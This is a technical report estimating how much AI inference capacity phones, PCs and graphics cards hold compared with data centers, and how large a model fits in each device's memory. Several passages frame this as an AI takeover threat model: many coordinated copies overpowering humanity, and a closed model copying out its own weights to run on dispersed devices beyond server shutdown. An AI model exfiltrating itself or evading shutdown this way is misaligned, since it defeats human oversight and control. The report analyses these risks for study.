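# Phones, laptops and cars as AI inference capacity outside data centers

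## What edge neural processors are and how copies of an AI are counted

An edge device is a computer that people own and use outside a data center, such as a phone, a laptop, a home PC or a car. Many edge devices now on sale contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of a chip built to do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks at low power. Manufacturers include NPUs mainly for modest tasks on the device, like cleaning up photographs or transcribing speech, but the same circuits can run language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and software agents. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, while training is the large one-off computation that creates the model. Inference on the strongest models happens in data centers. The capacity that edge devices could add matters to a debate about AI risk because some of the arguments depend on how many copies of an AI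 could run at once.

### The processors

A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, handles varied instructions and switches quickly between them. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of small threads side by side, and each thread can branch and fetch data independently. An NPU lacks most of this flexibility. In the usual design, described in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025), a matrix unit multiplies large blocks of low-precision numbers, a vector unit does the remaining steps, and a single thread drives a whole block at a time. Little of the chip is control logic, which helps keep power draw low. Qualcomm's Hexagon, found in many Android phones, and the NPUs in AMD and Intel laptop chips follow this design. The drawback is that an NPU works well only on large blocks of fixed shape and only where the maker's software supports the operation.

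Speed is usually given in TOPS, trillions of arithmetic operations per second, normally as a peak figure at 8-bit precision or lower. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, put a phone's CPU at about 0.5 TOPS, its GPU at about 4 and its NPU at over 15, though at different precisions. Specification sheets give higher figures. *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2025) lists 34 TOPS for the NPU of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 and 35 for Apple's A18.

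A consumer graphics card is a GPU on its own board, with its own fast memory and a far larger power supply than any phone has. A data-center accelerator has even faster memory and uses more power. Nvidia's H100, the common unit of comparison, reaches about 2,000 TOPS at 8 bits, so one H100-equivalent of computing power matches the peak speed of nearly 60 recent phone NPUs. Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, that the world's data centers would hold about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

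Edge and data-center processors differ as much in memory as in arithmetic. In a phone, the CPU, GPU and NPU share one pool of ordinary low-power memory. Data-center chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures for both. One current HBM stack holds 48 GB and delivers about 1,640 GB a second at 40 watts, while a 16 GB module of low-power memory delivers 51 GB a second at 3 watts. Ma and Patterson consider HBM infeasible in mobile devices. For language models, memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes a second that a processor can read from memory, often matters more than TOPS.

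| Processor | Peak arithmetic | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone CPU | about 0.5 TOPS (32-bit) | shared, 16 GB in the phones Cai and colleagues tested | 57–60 GB/s |
| Phone GPU | about 4 TOPS (16-bit) | the same pool | 57–60 GB/s |
| Phone NPU | over 15 TOPS (8-bit) | the same pool | about 40 GB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | about 2,000 TOPS (8-bit) | its own, about 90 GB | about 3,600 GB/s |

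### Inference, step by step

Language models handle text as tokens, word fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. A model's parameters, or weights, hold what it has learned and number in the billions. A device has to load those weights into memory before it can run the model. At 16-bit precision, each weight takes two bytes. Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte, so a billion parameters need about half a gigabyte.

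That arithmetic roughly divides models by where they can run. A phone-size model has quantized weights of up to about 4 GB, or some 8 billion parameters at 4 bits. A desktop-size model takes about 4 to 100 GB, which allows up to 200 billion parameters. A frontier-size model takes hundreds of gigabytes or more. Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of the network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 256 experts, as Ma and Patterson note. The parameters that any one token uses are called active parameters. The device must hold all the parameters in memory but reads only the active ones for each token, so a mixture-of-experts model can be too big for a machine that would otherwise run it quickly.

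Once the weights are loaded, the first phase is prefill, in which the processor works through the whole prompt in parallel. For a 1,000-token prompt, it reads each weight from memory once and uses it 1,000 times, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill also builds the KV cache, the model's working memory of the text so far. The model uses the cache to avoid recomputing earlier tokens, and the cache grows with the text.

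Then comes decode, when the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so for every new token the processor must read the active weights and the cache all over again. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the limit with a standard formula, the roofline model:

achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the processor's peak speed in operations per second, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations it performs on each byte it reads. At 4 bits, decoding for one user takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each half-byte weight, so I is about 4. Memory bandwidth therefore limits a phone NPU that reads 40 GB per second to B × I = 0.16 TOPS, about 1% of P. A phone CPU can compute fast enough to keep up with its memory at about four operations per byte, and it reads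 memory faster than the NPU does.

Cai and colleagues ran models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on four Qualcomm-based phones. An NPU processed prompts at 1,464 tokens a second with Qualcomm's own software and 115 with the open-source program llama.cpp, which used only the vector unit. Using the matrix unit made prompt processing more than ten times faster, but it didn't speed up decode, where both programs generated about 23 tokens a second. CPUs were usually the fastest at decode, at up to 70 tokens a second. A phone's TOPS rating is therefore a fair guide to how fast it processes prompts but a poor guide to how fast it generates text. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering run almost entirely in decode, where memory bandwidth and room for the cache set the speed.

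Data centers get around part of this limit by batching, which means serving many requests with each reading of the weights. Dean gives the example of a 10-trillion-parameter model, which takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter, on a hypothetical 2027 server chip that reads 720 TB a second. The chip serves 440 streams of text at once, and their caches take up another 11 TB. Each step reads all 16 TB, so the chip completes 45 steps a second and writes 19,800 tokens a second in total. With a single stream, it would have to read the 5 TB of weights for each token and would write only about 143 tokens a second, so batching multiplies the output nearly 140 times.

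A phone with one user has no requests from other users to batch. Someone running AI copies on it for their own purposes could start several streams, but each stream needs its own cache. In Dean's example, one cache is 25 GB, which is more than the memory of the phones above, though smaller models have smaller caches. Long texts make batching less effective in data centers too, because the processor must read each stream's cache separately.

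### Why the number of copies matters

An instance is one running copy of a model working on one stream of text. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people if there were enough of them and they coordinated. Using an earlier report on the cost of training human-level AI, he estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

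Scarce inference compute could limit how many copies of an AI can run at once. Recent models owe part of their ability to long reasoning, which uses compute every time they run. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord calculates that if developers scale up the inference behind each task a hundredfold instead of scaling up training, they can initially use a new model on only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level systems might even cost more than human labor. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the same point about copies. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude were reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. This is evidence that demand from paying customers exceeds supply, but it doesn't show how many copies could run on the same chips if someone used them all for one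 purpose.

The scarcity reply usually leaves out the compute in edge devices. These devices also matter to a second objection, that people could simply switch the servers off. Karnofsky grants that concentrated server sites would be a weak point for hostile AIs, but phones and home PCs are widely dispersed. However, a device can run only a model whose weights it has. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but someone would first have to leak or steal a closed model's weights, or the model would have to copy them out itself.

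### Counting copies by tokens

Instances are an awkward unit because one may run ten times as fast as another. A common solution is to divide the number of tokens a set of computers produces by the number a human worker processes in the same time.

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, did this for OpenAI and its model GPT-5. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each, added a quarter for use by other companies' software, and got 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

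Converting tokens into human workers is harder. Epoch assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day, which is about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. Epoch therefore made a second estimate from tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the count to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

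The figure covers only tasks that AI systems could already do. Epoch says OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, and acknowledges glossing over how fast the copies run. Speed matters because Epoch defines a worker by output. Producing 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day takes 8.3 tokens a second, so an instance running at that speed around the clock produces three human working days' worth of output every day.

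Most of the uncertainty comes from what is counted as equivalent to one human worker. Epoch would have found only about 100,000 workers if it had divided OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a speculative post on a personal blog, assumes 100 tokens a second for each worker, twelve times the human thinking speed Epoch used. It estimates 6.8 million workers worldwide in early 2026, about the same as Epoch's median for OpenAI alone some months earlier.

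Forecasts made this way can give far larger numbers. Dean predicted in April 2025 that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. By Epoch's thinking-speed measure, that is the daily output of roughly 240 million people. Dean's table for the last quarter of 2027 lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 93 million people by the same measure. Both forecasts depend on the scenario's very rapid AI progress and on specialized chips that did not exist when he wrote. Running more copies on the same chips also makes each copy slower. In Dean's worked example, a thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350.

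### Applying the count to devices

For edge devices the same division needs more terms, because most devices lack the memory for a large model and their owners are using them for other things. For each type of device:

instances = devices × share with enough memory × share of time available × (tokens a second produced ÷ tokens a second needed)

The total number of instances is the sum over phones, laptops, home PCs and cars. Suppose 40% of 1,000 PCs have enough memory, and each of those is available 30% of the time and generates 25 tokens a second. If a human-speed worker needs 8.3 tokens a second, the PCs amount to about 360 instances. Epoch's METR-based method implies that a worker needs 28 to 278 tokens a second over a working day, which reduces the count to 108 to 11 instances.

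When the last ratio falls below one, the formula counts each machine as a fraction of an instance. Ten PCs that each run at a tenth of human speed count as one instance, but they cannot finish a ten-hour job in ten hours unless the job can be split into parts. A capable instance is one that can carry out multi-hour computer work largely unaided, at about human working speed or faster, so a machine that is too slow does not run one, however many similar machines there are.

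"Capable" can also be defined by a fixed standard, what the best AI systems of late 2026 can do, or by a moving one, what the best systems can do in whatever year is under discussion. By the fixed standard, the number of capable instances on devices can rise even if nobody buys new hardware, as developers learn to fit the same ability into smaller models. By the moving standard, devices may never catch up. Dean expected the most intelligent model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming vastly more able. That would be remarkably fast, but 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits each still take up 1,000 GB, far more memory than any phone or ordinary laptop has.

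Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs that can do what a skilled person does from a computer. That level is fixed, though it may be higher than AI has reached today. But if the people resisting a takeover had the newest models running in data centers, copies a year or two out of date would be less useful against them, and a standard that moves with the newest models would be the better guide.

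## The combined computing power of phones, PCs and graphics cards

People use billions of phones and more than a billion PCs, so even weak chips add up to a lot of computing power. Under mid-range assumptions, the phones, PCs and consumer graphics cards now in use have a combined peak speed of about 33 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the combined speed of all the AI chips sold for data centers by the end of 2025, and probably less than that of all those sold by late 2026. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two or three, mainly because most phones are neither new nor expensive and their average speed is a guess.

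The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a 2023 estimate of the world's computing power, excluded phones, tablets and home PCs because using them for a shared purpose would probably be too difficult and their owners might not agree to it.

### Adding up the devices

Phones have the most reliable count. In *What Does Elon Musk Think About AI on Smartphones?*, Jarich puts the number of phones in use in mid-2025 at 4.5 billion. He heads GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association.

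Their speed is much less certain. The newest flagship chips reach up to 100 TOPS, by the account in TechRadar's *The 1000 TOPS consumer*, and the flagships of a year or two earlier reach about 35 to 40. But few phones in use have such chips. Phone sales are growing by only about 1% a year, as Jarich notes, so faster chips spread mostly as people replace old phones. Suppose that one phone in ten reaches 40 TOPS, four in ten reach 10, and the remaining half, with an early NPU or none, manage 1. The average is then:

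0.1 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 8.5 TOPS

The average could also plausibly be as low as 3 or as high as 15. Even 15 is well under half the flagship figure.

The inputs for PCs are all assumptions: 1.5 billion PCs in use, 20% of them with an NPU, and an average NPU speed of 25 TOPS. New laptops are faster, and TWIML AI's *Snapdragon Summit 2025* mentions PC chips with 80-TOPS NPUs, but the early laptop NPUs were several times slower and many are still in use. The assumptions give an average of 5 TOPS per PC, counting those without an NPU.

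Counting only the NPU understates the computing power of some laptops. Intel's *Lunar Lake AI Hardware Accelerators* (2024) advertises up to 120 TOPS for a laptop chip, of which the built-in graphics processor supplies 67 and the CPU and NPU together supply the other 53. If counting the other processors doubled the PC total, it would rise by about 4 million H100-equivalents. However, a laptop could reach its combined TOPS figure only by running all three processors at full speed at once, with shared memory and cooling.

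We assume that 200 million graphics cards with circuits for matrix arithmetic are in use, including those built into gaming laptops. A mid-range card reaches perhaps 100 TOPS at 8 bits, and the fastest reach several hundred.

| Device | Number in use | Share with an NPU | Average peak per device (8-bit) | Total in H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 4.5 billion (4.5–5 billion) | about half | 8.5 TOPS (3–15) | 19 million (7–38 million) | Jarich for the count, assumed speeds |
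| PCs | 1.5 billion (1.2–1.8 billion) | 20% (10–30%) | 5 TOPS (1–13.5) | 4 million (0.6–12 million) | assumed |
| Consumer graphics cards | 200 million (100–300 million) | not applicable | 100 TOPS (50–200) | 10 million (2.5–30 million) | assumed |
| Total | | | | 33 million (10–80 million) | |

The total would fall at either end of its range only if every input were off in the same direction, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle. Tablets, game consoles and watches would add some computing power, and cars are a separate case.

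Graphics cards make up about 3% of the devices in the table but supply 30% of the computing power. They also have their own fast memory. A card that reads 300 GB a second has the memory bandwidth of five phones at 60 GB a second, so 200 million such cards would match a billion phones. Anyone using edge devices for AI would get far more from a gaming PC than from a phone, and would have far fewer machines to manage.

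### The data-center fleet

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database is the natural basis for measuring data center computing power. It tracks sales of dedicated AI chips from Nvidia since 2022 and from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei since 2023 or 2024. Epoch converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

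Chip makers rarely disclose how many units they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates unit sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's revenue from data-center computing hardware among chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For Google's chips, which Google buys through Broadcom, it estimates the price by adding Broadcom's profit margin to an estimated manufacturing cost.

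Later company disclosures provide a partial check on Epoch's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its estimate for Amazon was less accurate, at 2.5 million Trainium2 chips when Amazon later announced 1.4 million. Since a Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's speed, the error was about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, a small part of the world total. For most of Epoch's 90% intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

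Epoch's count excludes Nvidia's gaming cards, although some AI practitioners use them, and Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars. It also excludes phone and PC processors because they are not dedicated AI accelerators. The device total above can therefore be added to Epoch's without double counting.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database launched in January 2026. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 explain most of the difference. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments by company, puts that quarter's total at about 4.5 million, of which Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5%.

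Not all of those chips were running, since installing them takes time. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page listing its findings up to late November 2026, reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that the amount of new capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. If quarterly sales grew from 4.5 million H100-equivalents at that 2.5-fold rate, chip makers would have sold around 42 million in all by the end of September 2026 and would reach 53 million by the end of the year. Google's chips fit this extrapolation well. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, about 22% of the extrapolated sales for all makers that quarter, and Google's share at the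 end of 2025 was also about 22%.

The 33 million H100-equivalents in consumers' hands would have been about 1.7 times the data-center total at the end of 2025, and would be about 0.6 times the total at the end of 2026. The estimate for consumer devices has such a wide range that either total could be larger, but data-center capacity is growing much faster than the number of phones.

Peak speed also understates how quickly data centers are improving at AI inference. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as 8-bit computing power.

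Consumer devices look more significant when compared with any single AI company's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The consumer total is 19 times OpenAI's. That comparison would matter to an AI or a group of people that could use consumer devices but not other companies' servers, though it doesn't account for how many of the devices anyone could use.

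### A billion phones in three units

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but the previous section showed that a model writing text for one user depends mainly on memory. Choosing a different unit can change the result several-fold. For example, we can compare a billion phones that each have 40 TOPS of peak speed, 60 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 8.4 GB of memory with H100s that each have 1,979 TOPS, 3,350 GB/s and 80 GB.

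| Measure | One phone | A billion phones | One H100 | H100s needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 40 TOPS | 40 billion TOPS | 1,979 TOPS | 20 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 60 GB/s | 60 billion GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 18 million |
| Memory capacity | 8.4 GB | 8.4 billion GB | 80 GB | 105 million |

The H100 figures are for the standard server version, and the memory figures are slightly lower than the rounded ones given earlier. Epoch AI also lists 80 GB. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of personal notes by calwoo, gives the same bandwidth and the same 1,979, but labels the speed as 16-bit. That number is the H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity, a technique that doubles the rating. The chip reaches it at 16 bits only with sparsity.

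Phones come closer to an H100 in memory capacity than in peak speed. It takes about 50 phones to match one H100's peak speed, but fewer than 10 to match its memory. If memory could be pooled freely, a billion phones could hold over 100 million copies of an 80 GB model.

Phones can't use their combined memory as a single pool, because each phone's processor reads only its own 8.4 GB, and the operating system and apps need part of that. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes 1,000 GB at 4 bits, which fills 13 H100s or about 120 phones. The H100s would sit in one building with fast links between them, and Nvidia sells most of its newer Blackwell chips in racks that connect 72 of them. The phones would have to send data to one another over Wi-Fi or mobile networks at every step.

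SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Nvidia racks and shows how much memory in one place matters, even inside a data center. On paper, the newer rack, whose chips have more memory, is up to 1.5 times as fast as the older one and costs 1.2 times as much, so it should deliver at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar. Running a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, it delivered up to 2.31 times as much. The extra memory allowed an arrangement of the model across the rack that would not fit on the older chips. Similarly, once a model is too big for a phone's memory, more TOPS will not let the phone run it alone.

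A billion phones at 40 TOPS is also a generous assumption. At the 8.5 TOPS assumed above, a billion phones match only 4.3 million H100s by peak speed. Memory varies less between old and new phones than NPU speed does. If the average phone had half the memory bandwidth and capacity of the example phone, a billion would still match 9 million H100s by bandwidth and over 50 million by capacity. An older phone may thus be better at generating text than one would expect from its TOPS, provided the model fits and the software can use the phone's CPU or graphics processor.

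### Why TOPS figures are hard to compare

According to Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* (2024), a TOPS rating follows from a processor's architecture and clock frequency, so engineers can calculate it without running a model:

TOPS = 2 × number of multiply-add units × clock frequency ÷ 1 trillion

The factor of 2 is there because each unit does a multiplication and an addition per cycle. An NPU with 16,384 units running at 1.2 billion cycles a second would be rated at about 39 TOPS. The calculation assumes that every unit has numbers to work on in every cycle, which rarely happens with a language model.

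The result also depends on how many bits each number has. Many chips can do twice as many operations a second at 4 bits as at 8, and twice as many at 8 as at 16. The Chip Letter quotes 26 trillion operations a second for one version of the H100 at 64 bits, the usual precision for scientific supercomputers, and 756 trillion, nearly 30 times as many, at 32 bits on the circuits designed for AI.

Sparsity adds another factor of two. Some chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighboring weights are zero, and makers often advertise the speed this allows. Most language models do not have their zeros arranged in this pattern, so the speed without the shortcut, called the dense speed, is the better guide. Epoch uses dense 8-bit speeds throughout, partly for this reason and partly because 8-bit operations are now common in both training and inference.

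Together the two factors can multiply a rating by four. A chip that reaches 40 TOPS at dense 8-bit precision could be advertised at 160 TOPS at sparse 4-bit precision, if it supports both. This may explain the claim in Live in the Future's *Nvidia's First Laptop CPU in a Decade Packs 1,000 TOPS* that an Nvidia laptop chip has 12.5 times the AI throughput of a Qualcomm one, which would put the Qualcomm chip at 80 TOPS. Nvidia normally rates its recent consumer chips at sparse 4-bit precision. If it did so here, the chip's dense 8-bit speed is about 250 TOPS, or three times Qualcomm's.

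Sustained speed is also lower than peak speed, and the gap depends heavily on the task. Even an H100 uses little of its peak when it generates text for one user. By calwoo's calculation, it can generate no more than 238 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. That takes about 3.3 trillion operations a second, well under 1% of the chip's peak. Phones also slow down when they get hot.

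Peak speed is still useful for comparing how fast devices read long prompts. But data centers get closer to their peak by batching requests, so comparing peaks overstates phones' relative capacity, even when all the figures are at the same precision.

### The case for a much larger total

In a thought experiment, Jarich suggests that the world's phones could have ten times the AI computing power of its data centers if they all had high-end chips. He multiplies 5 billion phones (rounded up from 4.5 billion) by 40 TOPS each to get 200 billion TOPS. For data centers, he imagines a future with about 5 million top-end Nvidia H200 processors at 4,000 TOPS each, or 20 billion TOPS in total. He acknowledges that very few phones have such chips today, that data-center chips may improve faster, and that it is unclear how anyone would tap into billions of phones.

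The 4,000 TOPS for the H200 is a sparse figure. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, so its dense speed is about 2,000 TOPS. If the phone figure is already dense, this correction raises the ratio of phones' peak speed to data centers' from 10 to 20. Replacing the imagined 5 million processors with the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted at the end of 2025 lowers the ratio to 5, and then using 4.5 billion phones with an average of 8.5 TOPS lowers it to about 1. Against the 53 million H100-equivalents extrapolated for the end of 2026, phones have a little over a third of the data centers' peak speed.

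The largest correction accounts for the phones people actually own. It is also the least certain, because the average of 8.5 TOPS is an assumption. However, the average could reach 40 TOPS only if almost everyone carried a recent flagship.

TechRadar, reporting forecasts from the consumer-electronics research firm Futuresource, describes a "1,000 TOPS consumer" who would carry that much computing power across their devices by 2030. Futuresource's Simon Forrest said this would be feasible but not commonplace. The firm forecasts an average of 450 to 550 TOPS for someone who carries a phone, a laptop, a smartwatch, smart glasses and perhaps one more wearable device. Most phone owners do not carry all of those. The tally above comes to about 15 TOPS for each phone in use, including everyone's PCs and graphics cards.

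Even someone who owns all five devices would get far less than a quarter of an H100's performance in use, although 500 TOPS is a quarter of its peak speed. The total is split among processors with separate memories, some of them tiny. Manufacturers ship 360 million pairs of wireless earbuds a year, and each earbud has its own chip, but no earbud could hold a language model of useful size. TechRadar notes that memory bandwidth and software matter as much as the headline TOPS figure.

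Chip makers have a commercial interest in large estimates of devices' combined computing power. AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026) argues that AI computing must spread across data centers, PCs and edge devices, and AMD sells chips for all of them. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check what a chip maker's figures measure before using them.

Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centers* (2025), a consultancy report, estimates that by 2030 the world will be short of 18.7 "QFLOPs" of computing for AI inference, and proposes on-device AI as a way to help fill the gap. One QFLOP is 10<sup>30</sup> operations. The shortfall is the difference between a projected demand of 32.8 QFLOPs and a projected data-center supply of 14.1. The report does not measure device supply, because its method includes no count of phones or PCs, no chip speeds and no estimate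 of how long devices are available. It treats the unmet demand as work that devices could take over, without showing that they have the capacity.

The demand estimate is also shaky. Access Partnership starts from 25 QFLOPs for generative AI in 2030, assumes this is 40% of all AI demand, and subtracts 10 to 25% for training. Read literally, those steps give 47 to 56 QFLOPs for inference, far above the 32.8 in its chart.

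Today's phones, PCs and graphics cards, equivalent to 33 million H100s, could supply about 2 QFLOPs a year, or 11% of the projected gap, if every one of them ran at peak speed day and night. This estimate treats the QFLOP as a yearly total. The report describes it as operations per second in one passage, but only a yearly total makes sense at this scale. One H100 running at its full dense 8-bit speed all year performs about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so supplying one QFLOP a year takes 16 million H100s.

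## How large a model fits in one device's memory

A device can run a model at full speed on its own only if its memory can hold all the weights plus everything else the device is running. At 4 bits per weight, the limit is about 5 billion parameters on an 8 GB phone, 13 billion on a 16 GB laptop, 40 billion on the largest consumer graphics card and 160 billion on a desktop with 128 GB. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more, and almost no consumer machine can hold one. Memory in new devices was growing until late 2025, when a shortage of memory chips began. The shortage will probably last until 2028 or later.

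### The memory budget

The memory needed to run a model is the sum of three amounts:

memory needed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + KV cache + memory held by the operating system and open apps

The memory needed for a model's weights, in gigabytes, is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per weight, divided by 8. A "4-bit" model usually takes slightly more than 4 bits per weight, because quantization software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale factor for each group. The processor needs the scale factor to turn the 4-bit codes back into ordinary numbers. With one 16-bit scale factor for every 32 weights, each weight takes 4.5 bits, so a model with 4 billion parameters takes 2.25 GB instead of 2 GB.

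The KV cache depends on the model's design and on the length of the text. For every token, each layer of the model stores lists of numbers known as keys and values, which the model uses when it looks back at earlier text:

cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. A language model processes earlier text through many attention heads in parallel. In older models, each attention head has its own keys and values. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 126 popular models of up to 7 billion parameters, describes a newer arrangement called grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values, or KV head. If four attention heads share each KV head, the cache shrinks to a quarter of its size.

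On a phone, the operating system and open apps may use half of the memory. Phones also shut down apps when memory runs short, so opening the camera or a game may cause the phone to shut down a model that takes up all the free memory.

### Three worked cases

If the system and apps on a phone with 8 GB of memory use 4 GB, a model with 4 billion parameters can use the other 4 GB. Its weights take 2.25 GB and the program's working buffers perhaps 0.3 GB, which leaves about 1.45 GB for the cache. A typical model of this size has 36 layers with 8 KV heads per layer, and each head stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. At two bytes per number, every token adds about 147 KB, so the cache has room for about 10,000 tokens, or 7,500 words.

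The same model at 8 bits per weight would fill the free 4 GB by itself. A model with 8 billion parameters would take 4.5 GB at 4 bits, so it would not fit unless the owner closed some apps.

Ten thousand tokens are enough for a conversation or a short document. Long tasks on a computer usually need at least ten times as many, judging by METR's tests of GPT-5. Software can summarize or drop old text as the model works, but the model loses details it may need later.

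A 32 GB graphics card has much more room. A model with 30 billion parameters takes about 17 GB at 4 bits. Apps on a PC mostly use the computer's main memory, so the display and the program's buffers need only about 2 GB of the card's memory. That leaves 13 GB for the cache. If the model has 64 layers and 8 KV heads of 128 numbers, each token takes 262 KB, and the cache can hold about 50,000 tokens. The owner could use that space for one long text or for five streams of 10,000 tokens each, which would allow some batching. Storing the cache at 8 bits would double the number of tokens it can hold, usually with little loss of quality. At 8 bits per weight, however, the weights alone would take about 32 GB.

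Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take about 525 GB, not counting scale factors or cache. Holding them would require the entire memory of 63 phones with 8.4 GB each, 17 graphics cards with 32 GB or five desktops with 128 GB. Even at one bit per parameter, the model would take 131 GB, more than one of those desktops has.

### How much memory devices have

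The average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB of working memory (DRAM), up from 7.4 GB a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026). Huawei had the highest average among the major brands, at 12 GB. Apple's average rose 2.2 GB in a year to almost 10 GB, mostly because the iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB. Phones that cost $600 or more averaged about 11 GB.

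Average memory grew much less in cheaper phones, by 8% in those under $100, 3% in those from $100 to $399 and 2% in those from $400 to $599. The overall average grew by over 13%, so most of the increase came from expensive phones having more memory or making up a larger share of sales.

December is also a strong month for iPhones, so the figure is probably above the full-year average. TrendForce (2026), another market research firm, projects an average of 8.5 GB for 2026, 10% more than the year before. That implies about 7.7 GB for 2025.

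The phones people already own have less memory than new ones. If people keep a phone for about four years, the average across the 4.5 billion in use is probably near 7 GB. Memory varies widely between phones, so the average doesn't show how many could run a given model. Suppose 25% of phones in use have 4 GB, 30% have 6 GB, 30% have 8 GB and 15% have 12 GB, a split chosen to give an average of 7 GB. About 2 billion phones could then hold the 4-billion-parameter model above, and about 700 million could hold one twice that size.

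New laptops now ordinarily have 16 GB of memory. Microsoft requires at least that much in Copilot+ PCs, its label for computers that run AI features locally, and many higher-end systems were moving to 32 GB or more in 2025, according to the research firm IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025). Shops were still offering some 16 GB laptops for under $500 in late 2026 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). Many older laptops have 8 GB, and Windows and a web browser can fill most of that.

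Consumer graphics cards mostly have 8, 12 or 16 GB of memory. Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090 have 24 GB and its RTX 5090 has 32 GB, but these are expensive and few people own them. If 5% of the 200 million cards assumed earlier had 24 GB or more, there would be 10 million such cards. Most gaming PCs therefore can't fit a larger model on the card than a good phone or laptop can hold, though they run it much faster.

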